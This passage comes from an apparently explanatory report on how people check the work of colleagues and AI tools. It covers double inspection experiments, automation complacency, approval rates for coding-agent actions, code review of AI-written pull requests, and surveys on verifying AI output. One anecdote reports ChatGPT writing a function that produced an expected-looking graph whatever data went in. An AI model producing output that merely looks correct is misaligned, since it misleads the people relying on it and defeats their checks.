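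In the first experiment, with 60 people, second inspectors could not see what the first had found. In the second, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that they believed the first had made. Cymek had scripted these marks to identify every target in the first 240 images and none of the nine targets in the last 80. The table shows the share of unmarked targets that people found. The bottom row is calculated from the lone inspectors' results.

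| | First inspector's marks hidden | First inspector's marks shown (last 80 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Lone inspector | 40% | 36% |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% |
| Pair together | 71% | 67% |
| Two independent lone inspectors | 64% | 59% |

In both experiments, pairs found far more targets than one person and slightly more than two independent people would have. The second comparison deserves little weight because each group had only about 20 people, and those in teams may have been slightly better searchers by chance. The experiments could have missed a moderate amount of loafing for the same reason, but they showed no sign of any when the marks were hidden.

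In the first experiment, pairs also raised more false alarms than lone inspectors (3.0 on average, against 1.6) and spent nearly twice as long on each image (15.3 seconds against 8.0). Some of their advantage may have come from the extra time. Without a comparison to lone inspectors who go through the images twice, we don't know whether the bank should hire a second reviewer or give the first one more time.

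When second inspectors could see marks, they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than the 8.9 seconds that first inspectors spent. Lone inspectors spent 7.6 seconds, which is not significantly more than second inspectors did. Most of the gap between first and second inspectors seems to come from first inspectors taking extra care because they knew a colleague would see their work, rather than from second inspectors loafing.

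Other experiments that Cymek describes found clearer evidence of loafing among people who checked second. In two of these experiments, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. They did not loaf when the first inspector's ratings were hidden, but second inspectors who saw ratings from a highly reliable colleague made far fewer checks and missed more defects. Even then, pairs found more defects than people working alone.

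A laboratory study of document checking is closer to the work at the bank. Second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed the document, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. Similarly, people who inspected images of a copper component found as many flaws after a supposedly expert colleague had checked the images as after an ordinary one had, perhaps because they could see that the expert had missed a third of the flaws.

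It is unclear why people loafed when they watched a system side by side but not when they inspected in turn without seeing each other's results. Having several tasks at once cannot fully explain the difference, because the people checking chemicals also had several tasks. The reason may be that an inspector has a pile of images to get through whatever her colleague does, while someone monitoring a process can leave a cross-check to a partner who may be making it at that moment. If so, the bank should worry most about reviewers who share one queue of memos and can each assume that someone else has opened the accounts.

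### Double reading and double-checking in medicine

Double review is also used outside the laboratory in mammography, where two radiologists often read the same images. Only three to five in every 1,000 screening cases involve cancer. According to Cymek's summary, some studies found that two readers detect slightly more cancers than one, another found no difference, and another concluded that the false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected.

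If one radiologist finds 70% of cancers, roughly the rate in the clinic study described earlier, two independent readers would find 91%. A slight advantage for two readers over one therefore suggests that they miss many of the same cancers, or that they search less carefully when they share the work. The mammogram studies did not measure how long or where the radiologists looked, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. One study compared readers who knew their colleague's diagnosis with readers who did not. Those who did not know were marginally better at detecting cancer but raised slightly more false alarms.

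The outcome also depends on what a clinic does when its two readers disagree. If either reader can recall a woman for tests, the pair catches every cancer that either one catches, but also produces every false alarm that either one raises. If both readers have to agree, the pair catches fewer cancers than one reader would. Two independent readers who each find 70% of cancers would both find only 49%. A second layer can therefore do harm even when nobody becomes less careful, and this could happen at the bank if the analyst's objection counted only when her manager shared it.

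Hospitals also ask a second nurse or doctor to check drug doses. Few studies in high-risk industries have compared two-person checks with one-person checks. They have not shown that two people find more errors, but they are too few to rule out a useful benefit. Interview studies that Cymek cites suggest that staff may feel less responsible when a colleague will check the dose, neglect the double check when short of time, or defer to someone senior.

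A double check can also mean different things on different wards, though the hospital records each of them as a double check. One nurse may check the dose by working it out again from the prescription. Another may read through her colleague's arithmetic and find it plausible, which is probably not a check because she has compared it with nothing independent. A third may find the error but defer to a doctor and keep quiet.

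### When the first reviewer is a machine

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others believed a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and they saw its marks on the defects. The marks identified every defect on the first 240 boards and all but five on the last 80.

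People working alone found 4.2 of these five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched about the same share of each board and took about the same time, so the people working after the robot missed more defects even though they hadn't skipped the checks. A time log would not have revealed the problem. The researchers suggest that these people kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered, rather like Bainbridge's operators who wrote down readings without noticing them.

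The evidence is thin because it depends on five defects. The reported p-value of 0.029 also appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

A more serious problem is that the two groups encountered unmarked defects at very different rates. People working alone had 24 to find in every block of 80 boards. People working after the robot had none to find in the first 240 boards, so they had good reason to expect none in the last block. The low-prevalence effect could have made them miss more defects, regardless of who had marked the earlier ones. The same applies to second inspectors who see a reliable colleague's marks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need another group that worked alone on boards with equally few defects.

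The robot was still valuable. People working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects and missed about 19. If people working after the robot accepted all its marks, together they missed fewer than two. They would have missed fewer than one if those people had been as attentive as the people working alone. The person and the robot did far better than one person alone, but badly compared with two independent reviewers.

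Skitka found a similar pattern in another flight-simulator experiment, with 80 students. Students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without one missed 0.2 of them. Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 and students without it to 84. People who work with a machine seem careless when judged only on the errors it misses, even when the person and machine together do better than the person alone.

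None of these experiments tests exactly what would happen if the bank told the analyst that an AI reviewer had already passed a memo. The robot pointed to defects, whereas an AI reviewer that passes a memo gives her nothing to look at. The researchers chose a robot because people tend to treat physical machines as social partners, so software might have a weaker effect. But the effect could also be stronger, because the analyst would work with the AI reviewer for months, while the students spent about 90 minutes on the task. A direct test would give every participant the same memos with the same errors and tell only half of them that an AI reviewer had passed the memos.

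### When both reviewers are language models

The bank could also have one language model review another's draft, or add a second AI reviewer. Two models may miss the same errors, which is a bigger problem than loafing in the usual sense, because a model does not save effort by relying on another's work.

There are good reasons to expect this. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and their developers train them in similar ways. At the bank, they would also receive the same inputs. If the software that extracts the borrower's accounts leaves out the notes, no model can find the missing guarantee. If both models have learned to use the same wrong profit figure in the ratio, both will approve a memo that uses it.

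As with human reviewers, a second model helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If each model misses 20% of errors, and the second misses half of those the first missed, adding the second model halves the number of uncaught errors. If their misses were independent, it would cut that number by four fifths.

The bank could use memos with known errors to measure the overlap, by counting how many of the errors that the first model missed the second missed too. If the second model misses 20% of all errors but 50% of those the first missed, the misses overlap. Counting how often two models give the same wrong answer to a test question is a less direct measure. Two reviewers can miss the same error for different reasons, and it still gets through. Two models that give different wrong answers at least disagree, which might prompt someone to check the source.

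The overlap in weaknesses between the drafting model and the reviewing model probably matters most. The reviewer has to find the drafting model's errors, and if it has similar weaknesses, it may be worst at finding those errors. It could perform well on memos written by people and still be a poor check on this tool.

### Effort, trust and shared blind spots

A later reviewer may add little because she tries less hard, because she trusts the earlier reviewer's judgement, or because neither of them can see the error. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues propose the term *algorithmic loafing* for mindlessly following a machine's recommendations. The term fits people who follow the machine to save effort, but not those who work hard and still trust it too much.

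The effect of expected feedback in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* is the clearest evidence that effort matters. Expecting feedback most likely worked by making people try harder, since it did not make their partners less reliable or give them a better view of the process.

Trust is harder to isolate, because a reliable partner also gives people a reason to save effort. In the 2024 experiment with visible marks, second inspectors spent nearly as long on each image as lone inspectors but raised far fewer false alarms, 0.4 on average against 1.6. If they had only been saving effort, they should have saved more time. They seem instead to have trusted the first inspector, demanding stronger evidence before marking something she had left unmarked. That is reasonable when the first inspector is good, because an area she has left unmarked probably contains no target. It becomes harmful when she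 performs poorly, as the scripted inspector did in the last 80 images.

Reviewers who share blind spots tend to miss the same things. In the 2024 experiment with hidden marks, first inspectors found 50% of targets and second inspectors found 46%. Together they found 71%, compared with about 73% if their misses had been independent, so their misses overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict.

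But finding an error in a loan memo takes more knowledge than recognising a letter E. If the bank's training course taught all three signers to use the wrong profit figure, each could open the accounts, do the division carefully and still approve a wrong ratio. Individual feedback would help them find the error only if it came from someone who knew the right figure, and hiding the earlier signatures would not help.

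## What usage logs show

In the experiments so far, people worked on tasks a researcher had chosen, usually for an hour or two. Usage logs, which software records while people work, cover real jobs over months. At the bank, the document system could record when the analyst opened each memo, how long she took to approve it, what she changed, and what she asked the tool.

A usage log would not record that the reviewer had the accounts open in another window, did the division in her head, or called the loan officer. A very short gap before approval is fair evidence that she did not check the memo at length, but a long gap proves little, because she could have spent forty minutes reading carefully or at lunch. Most logs also don't record whether the memo was right, so they can't be used to calculate what share of errors reviewers catch.

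### Conversations with a chatbot

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looks for signs of checking in 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. Each conversation had several exchanges, and all took place during one week in January 2026. A language model recorded which of 11 behaviours appeared in each conversation. Three of the behaviours concern evaluation: pointing out missing context, checking facts, and questioning Claude's reasoning.

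In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were less likely than those in the other 8,621 to identify missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or question the reasoning (3.1). But they were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 points), give examples (13.4) and refine the result over several rounds (9.7).

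With this many conversations, even the smallest of these gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. How much the gaps matter depends on the base rates, which the report's text does not give. A fall of 3.7 points is small if users normally check facts in 40% of conversations, but it nearly halves the rate if they normally do so in 8%.

The Decoder's *Polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors* presents the result as cause and effect. But Anthropic only compared conversations with and without artifacts, whereas Atlassian had varied the polish itself. Anthropic suggests that users may treat finished-looking work as finished, but offers two other explanations. Facts may matter less in these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, than in tasks like writing a legal analysis. Or users may evaluate the artifact elsewhere, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague.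 This last explanation is a serious possibility, because running code is the obvious way to test it and leaves no trace in the chat.

Another explanation for the largest gap is that users who state their goal and give examples at the start leave less missing context to point out later.

The behaviours are also imprecise measures of checking. Asking Claude to explain its reasoning is not an independent check, and a user can refine a chart by repeatedly asking for different colours without comparing any of its figures with their source. Anthropic found that users were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning in conversations where they refined the result, but those conversations were probably longer, which gives any behaviour more chances to appear.

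### Approving a coding agent's actions

AI agents that write code also run commands, some of which can delete files or send data outside the company. For most of the period these logs cover, the default settings of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had it ask users to approve each action before taking it. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presents a plan instead, they reject it 39% of the time.

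Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, but grants that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The figure for plans suggests that users push back when a decision seems worth their attention, though some may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

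Many users turn off an AI agent's requests for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

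One interpretation of the logs is that people stop looking once nothing has gone wrong for a while, as the rare-errors explanation predicts. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that people move from approving every step to monitoring the work overall and stepping in when needed. The rise in interruptions slightly favours Anthropic's interpretation. It is weak evidence because a user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, while a user who has turned off approval requests can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people paid no more attention than before, or somewhat less.

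The reasons for interrupting weaken the case further. About 32% of interruptions added missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% applies at every level of experience, corrections and added context rose with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

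The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Some of the apparent change with experience may come from casual users dropping out.

Checking the overall result instead of each step works for some kinds of mistakes but not others. A developer who skips the individual commands but tests the finished code may find more errors than one who reads every command. However, testing at the end comes too late to stop a command from deleting a customer database.

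In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build with its models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that labelled the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But companies may have staff review the finished work, and Anthropic cannot see that review.

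### Twice the code, and not twice the reviewers

In code review, a developer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague normally looks at it before the developer merges it into the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

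| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
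| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, the number with a written comment rose by about two thirds even though their share fell by almost half. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have approved most of the extra work without commenting.

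A reviewer who approves silently may have checked thoroughly and found nothing, and a comment may only be about style. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers had run out of time, and rare errors, polish or layers of review aren't needed to explain it. The comparison between pull requests also fits this explanation. Once the CTO had set the goal, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They were no less likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to a decision. If reviewers had grown careless about AI code in particular, one would expect them to have given it less attention. This comparison is weaker for the last months, when the company labelled almost 90% of pull requests as AI-written, leaving few others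 to compare them with.

The study cannot rule out the layered-review explanation either, since people may have become less careful because an AI reviewer had already checked the code. The company also began approving some changes automatically. If it no longer expected a person to look at those changes, they went unchecked because management had dropped the requirement, not because reviewers skipped it.

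Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Merging sped up overall because more changes were merged without such a comment, according to He and colleagues. The time data do not measure how long anyone spent reading.

### Why flat revert rates settle little

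The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company. It should have risen if less thorough review had let more errors through.

Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 errors and reviewers catch 80% of them. Ten errors get through, and developers later notice and revert half of those, or five. If AI tools then halve the errors to 25 and reviewers catch only 60%, ten still get through and developers still revert five. The code is as good as before, despite the lighter review.

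But suppose the number of errors stays at 50 and reviewers catch 60%, so 20 get through. If developers notice and revert only a quarter of those, because fewer people have read the code, there are again five reverts, and the revert rate is the same even though twice as many errors got past review. The revert rate can also stay flat because developers with a fast coding tool would rather patch a fault than undo the whole change.

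He and colleagues found some evidence that developers fixed more bugs when they used AI. They estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-labelled change than in the week after merging any other change. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The one-week comparison misses bugs that a colleague fixed or that nobody noticed for months.

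The merge rate is also hard to interpret. He and colleagues call it essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that went unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more work, or developers may have abandoned more drafts because drafts took less effort to produce. The researchers claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality, and these measures can't support much more than that.

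### Experience with agents in open-source projects

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public code repositories, mostly during the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the earliest and latest tenths of reviews, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

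Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the results. They argue that reviewers who had come to trust the agents for good reason would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. But under the threshold model from earlier, a reviewer who correctly learns that errors are rarer has less reason to inspect. Better code also gives her less to comment on, and she can approve a change without writing anything, while a request for changes normally needs an explanation. So she would approve more and comment less even if she read every line.

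The study did not measure code quality, as its authors acknowledge. The agents also received updates during 2025, and developers may have learned which tasks to give them. The data therefore show that reviewers became more approving, but not whether they were right to. This trend contrasts with reviewers' own accounts, since most respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones.

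The median time before a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues attribute this to changes waiting longer in the queue, which is more plausible than reviewers reading far more carefully.

Review counts can also mislead, because many reviewers are now machines. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection of agent-written pull requests, so the two studies are not independent. Of 33,596 such pull requests, 61% had no review, though some may never have been merged. In repositories that had both kinds, 71% of AI-written changes and 65% of human-written ones received a review. People did the review without AI help for only 8% of the reviewed AI-written changes, compared with 25% of the human-written ones.

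A person took part in reviewing about 30% of all the AI-written changes, nearly the same share as for human-written changes (31%). What people wrote differed more. About 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written changes. Some of the remaining comments were remarks like "thanks", so not all of them are evidence that someone checked the change.

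An average review rate can also hide a few people whose work is reviewed much less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use. The rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced most of it. For a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes, so part of the difference existed before the tools.

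Other results are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI received no explicit review before people closed them. Among these, changes from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members, though one might expect the reverse. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. They may have done so because they read the AI-written code more closely or because it was worse.

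### Known errors, and a record of who looked

A log study can separate justified trust from neglect only if it records which items contained errors and who looked for them. Anthropic met the first condition in a test it ran before replacing most permission requests with automatic screening. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

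This is a real detection rate, and it is low. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also had a product reason to publish a poor result for manual approval. Because the result counts only approvals, it doesn't distinguish testers who never read the command from those who read it and missed the danger.

The bank could tell these apart by deliberately placing a few known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among the memos and recording whether the analyst opened the accounts. An analyst may open the accounts without comparing the figures, but one who approves a seeded memo without opening them has clearly skipped the check.

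Whether she was right to skip the checks depends on how often the tool makes mistakes, which seeded errors don't measure. To estimate that rate, the bank would need someone to thoroughly check a random sample of the memos she approved unopened. If auditors who miss nothing found no errors in about 160 memos, the bank could be 95% confident that the error rate was below the earlier threshold of 1.875% and her trust was justified. At $30 a check, this would cost about $4,800. If they found eight errors, a rate of 5%, she should have been opening the accounts.

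## What people say about their own checking

Usage logs can show that someone approved a piece of work quickly, but not why. To find out why, researchers usually ask people, and two large surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, about 75% of people said they check AI output at least sometimes, while in the other, 66% of employees said they had relied on it without evaluating it.

### Three quarters say they check

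The 75% comes from a May 2025 survey by Kelley and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. The 1,503 respondents matched the US population on age, gender, race, region and income. In an open-ended question, the researchers asked whether people check results from generative AI, and if so, why and how. Of the 951 who answered, 890 gave a relevant reply. The number who answered is almost the same as the number who had said they use generative AI (950), so the results probably describe users rather than all Americans.

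One of the researchers sorted the replies into categories. About 75% of the 890 said they check at least sometimes, and 24% said they rarely or never do. The first group includes people who wrote little more than "yes". 25% of the 890 described comparing results with other sources, and some of the others who check meant that they look over the grammar or tone. The share who compare output with something independent could therefore be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

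People's reasons for not checking match the quantities in the threshold model. Some use AI only for unimportant tasks, where an error would do them little harm. Some trust it, so they expect few errors. Others object to the time and effort checking takes, like the respondent who uses AI "to be quick" and called checking "an extra step".

Trust is the hardest of these reasons to take at face value. One respondent wrote, "I hardly ever check the results from Ai because it's usually pretty accurate." Someone who hardly ever checks has little basis for knowing how accurate the results are. Suppose two people each receive 100 answers, ten of them wrong, including three that are obviously wrong. The one who checks everything finds nine errors, and the one who checks nothing notices three. In a survey of such people, those who check less would report fewer errors because they miss more of them,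 but this could easily be misread as good results making people careless.

Another result is mild evidence against the idea that people learn from using AI that its errors are rare. If they did, users should be less likely than non-users to say that AI often makes mistakes, but Kelley and colleagues found no significant difference after adjusting for attitudes and familiarity. People who called themselves very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes, compared with people unfamiliar with it. However, the attitudes they adjusted for included how useful people find AI. Good results presumably make AI seem more useful, so the adjustment may have hidden some of what people learned from experience.

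Some respondents said they would like to know how often AI is wrong, which is the error rate in the threshold model. They did not know this rate when they were deciding whether to check.

### Waiting for something to look wrong

About 11% of the 890 people said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that hard-to-spot errors may never prompt such a check.

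A person who checks this way also gets misleading feedback. She looks up the answers that seem odd, finds that many of them are wrong, and concludes that she is good at spotting errors. She never looks up the others, so she does not learn how many errors she accepted. The bank's analyst might look up the ratio of 4.1 because it seems odd, feel reassured about her instincts, and never notice the missing loan guarantee.

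*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used language models. About two thirds of the users had noticed a hallucination, and 58% of that group said poor content gave it away. People can report only the hallucinations they noticed, so those in otherwise good content would rarely be counted.

### The question behind the 66%

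*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The sample included more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Of the employees who use AI, 34% said they had never "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work, 24% said they rarely had, and 42% said they had done so at least sometimes.

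The 66% includes everyone who did not answer "never", from an employee who once pasted in an AI-written lunch invitation without checking it to one who forwards unread reports every day.

People who cite the 66% figure often make it sound like a habit. *Calibrated Trust*, for example, states that 66% of employees rely on language models' output without verifying its accuracy. The figure is the share who said they had relied on output without evaluating it, and fewer people do so habitually. The paper also replaces "evaluating" with "verifying". An employee can evaluate an answer by thinking it over and deciding that it sounds right, without comparing it with anything, so the share who have skipped a check may be higher than 66%.

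An analyst who checks most memos against the accounts but once used an AI meeting summary without looking at the minutes belongs in both the 75% and the 66%. If both percentages applied to the same group, at least 41% of that group would be in both.

| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | Checking at least sometimes | 75% |
| Kelley and colleagues | Comparing results with other sources | 25% |
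| Gillespie and colleagues | Ever relying on output at work without evaluating it | 66% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Doing so sometimes or more often | 42% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Engaging critically most of the time or always (average of several questions) | about 50% |

The last row gets much less attention than the 66%, though one of the questions behind it was how often people check output for accuracy before using it. *Calibrated Trust* cites a lower figure from the consulting firm EY, whose 2025 index found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI content. Survey figures can be used to argue either that people check or that they don't, depending on whether they count people who check "ever", "sometimes" or "regularly".

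Gillespie and colleagues also found that careless and careful use go together. Among employees with AI training, 63% reported complacent or inappropriate use, a measure that also covers breaking company policy, compared with 46% of those without training. The trained employees were also more likely to engage critically most of the time or always (53% against 40%). Frequent use explains some of this, since people who use AI more have more chances to do both, but the differences remained when the researchers controlled for how often people used AI.

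### Trust, knowledge and strain

In a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues, the strongest predictor of whether employees said they engaged critically with AI was AI literacy, meaning knowledge of AI and skill in using it (a coefficient of 0.41). Employees with more trust in AI at work reported less critical engagement (−0.24). This could be because people check less when they think errors are rare, or because people who seldom check see few reasons for distrust.

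Employees who had seen AI improve their performance reported more critical engagement (0.21), which counts against the view that good results make people careless. This evidence is not decisive, because AI can save someone time or give her ideas while still making plenty of errors. All of these figures are also self-ratings, and an employee who thinks she is good with AI will probably rate both her knowledge and her scrutiny highly.

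The survey offers some support for the more ordinary explanation that people lack time. Employees who felt more strain at work tended to report more complacent use (a correlation of 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation). The knowledge workers Lee and colleagues surveyed in 2025 also named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically, though many described looking up the tool's references or consulting independent sources. Kelley and colleagues note that these workers described their checking after cognitive priming, meaning that the researchers had first brought critical thinking to their minds. The priming may have led them to remember more of it.

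### Do people who call themselves careless miss more errors?

Self-reports would be more useful if they predicted what people do. *When humans stop thinking*, a 2026 paper by Le and Kunz in the *Journal of Service Management*, offers a rare chance to compare self-reports with behavior. In six experiments with 1,370 people, Le and Kunz studied "AI complacency", which they define as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output.

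In the first study, 200 participants imagined working at a marketing agency and accepted or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were accurate. One wrongly said that the shop was open around the clock, and another promised free shipping on every order, when the offer applied only to orders above $50. Some participants read that they must verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others read that basic verification was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

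Le and Kunz also gave each participant a complacency score. Each additional point was associated with about 1.75 times the odds of accepting the false opening hours and 1.6 times the odds of accepting the false shipping offer. The score was not significantly associated with accepting the accurate posts, so it did not simply reflect a tendency to accept everything.

The paper's main claim is that people become complacent because they aren't accountable for monitoring the output. The evidence is weaker than the experimental design suggests, because the main analyses relate complacency to how accountable participants said they felt, rather than to which instructions they had read. Careless people may simply feel less accountable. In a second experiment, with 160 retail workers, those who felt less accountable had higher complacency scores, and people with higher scores more often accepted an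 error. But among people with similar complacency scores, those who felt less accountable accepted an error slightly less often. This difference could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, it nearly cancels out the increase in accepted errors associated with complacency.

Le and Kunz treat accepting a false post as a sign that the participant deliberately skipped the check. Some participants may instead have compared the post with the shop's details and missed the mistake. The experiments recorded decisions, so their results cannot distinguish failed checks from skipped ones.

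In a later experiment about a customer's refund, the link between feeling unaccountable and being complacent was strongest when participants read a complicated procedure and imagined having several other urgent tasks. This again suggests that workload matters. An analyst with a doubled quota and a long memo is in much the same position.

### Checking that lapses and resumes

Interviews can cover one person's habits over a longer period. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, 31 of 36 graduate students said they verify answers outside the language model, 25 described losing trust in it, and 35 named hallucinations as a risk. Their checking persisted, as the threshold model predicts for people who think errors are common. Academia also punishes invented references, so graduate students may be unusually careful.

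One doctoral student described handing more and more statistical programming to ChatGPT over about two years, and forgetting basic steps such as how to set up a table of data. Then the student found that a graph stayed the same no matter what data went into it. ChatGPT had written a function that produced the expected-looking result, and the student had accepted the code without noticing this. After that, the student went back to consulting documentation first and ChatGPT last.

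The student found the error because the graph behaved strangely, not because of a routine check. If the made-up function had responded plausibly to new data, the student might have told the interviewer that the tool was reliable. People who never learn of their unchecked errors can't describe them, so interviews probably make lapses seem to correct themselves more often than they do.

In *Calibrated Trust*, the researchers showed respondents an example of a hallucination, and a few who had apparently not known about the problem lost trust while answering the questions. One, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." If the researchers had asked about trust before showing the example, this respondent would have reported more of it.

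### What people cannot report

People also tend to give answers that make them look good. Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may have under-reported careless use, even in an anonymous survey. The same tendency would inflate the share who say they check, which was 75%.

Even honest people can't report errors they never found. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, but that figure may leave out employees who made mistakes without noticing. When asked about hallucinations, a respondent in *Calibrated Trust* said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". People can therefore report in a survey that they skipped a check, but they can report very little about checks that missed an error.

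People may also not know why they stopped checking. The three usual explanations are that errors are rare, the writing is polished, and there is another reviewer. Respondents volunteer only the first, and the other two are not among the reasons for not checking that Kelley and colleagues report.

This silence is only weak evidence that polish doesn't matter, since someone who believes an answer because it is well written will probably say she believed it because it was right. People do seem to know that clean text can be wrong: 30% of respondents said that generative AI never makes typos or grammatical errors, but only 11% said it never gets facts wrong. They may not remember this while reading, though. Researchers bring up polish more readily than users do. In *The silent threat of AI complacency* (Wright, 2026), Le and Kunz blame "the machine's fluent presentation" for a false sense of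 security, though none of their six experiments varied how fluent the output was.

Respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues who mentioned other people gave them as a reason to check. They did not want to send a client something wrong or look stupid to their readers. Cymek's first inspectors also seemed to take extra care when they knew a colleague would see their work. But many people use AI for personal tasks that nobody else reviews, so few of them could rely on a later reviewer. Le and Kunz, however, report that complacency reduced people's willingness to oversee AI output more when team members' tasks depended on one another. They had expected this because people in such teams may assume that others are monitoring quality. Their study measured willingness to check, not the number of errors found.

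The answers are also getting old. Fieldwork for the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and Kelley and colleagues finished theirs in May 2025. Kelley and colleagues note that people's inclination to check may change as models make fewer or subtler mistakes, so asking the same questions again could give quite different results.

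A more specific question would help more than a larger sample. Just after the analyst approves a memo, the bank could ask her what she compared it with and why she stopped there, rather than whether she usually checks. It could then look up whether she opened the accounts. If she says she compared the ratio with accounts she never opened, the bank has reason to trust her other answers less. If she says she skipped the check because she had nine more memos to finish by five o'clock, her manager can reduce the quota and see whether she starts opening the accounts again.

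## Documented failures: reports and court filings that passed review

When someone finds a false citation in a finished document, the people who produced it may have to explain who checked what. Their explanations are more specific than survey answers, and some are sworn, but the people giving them have an obvious motive to make the lapse look innocent.

### Lacey v. State Farm

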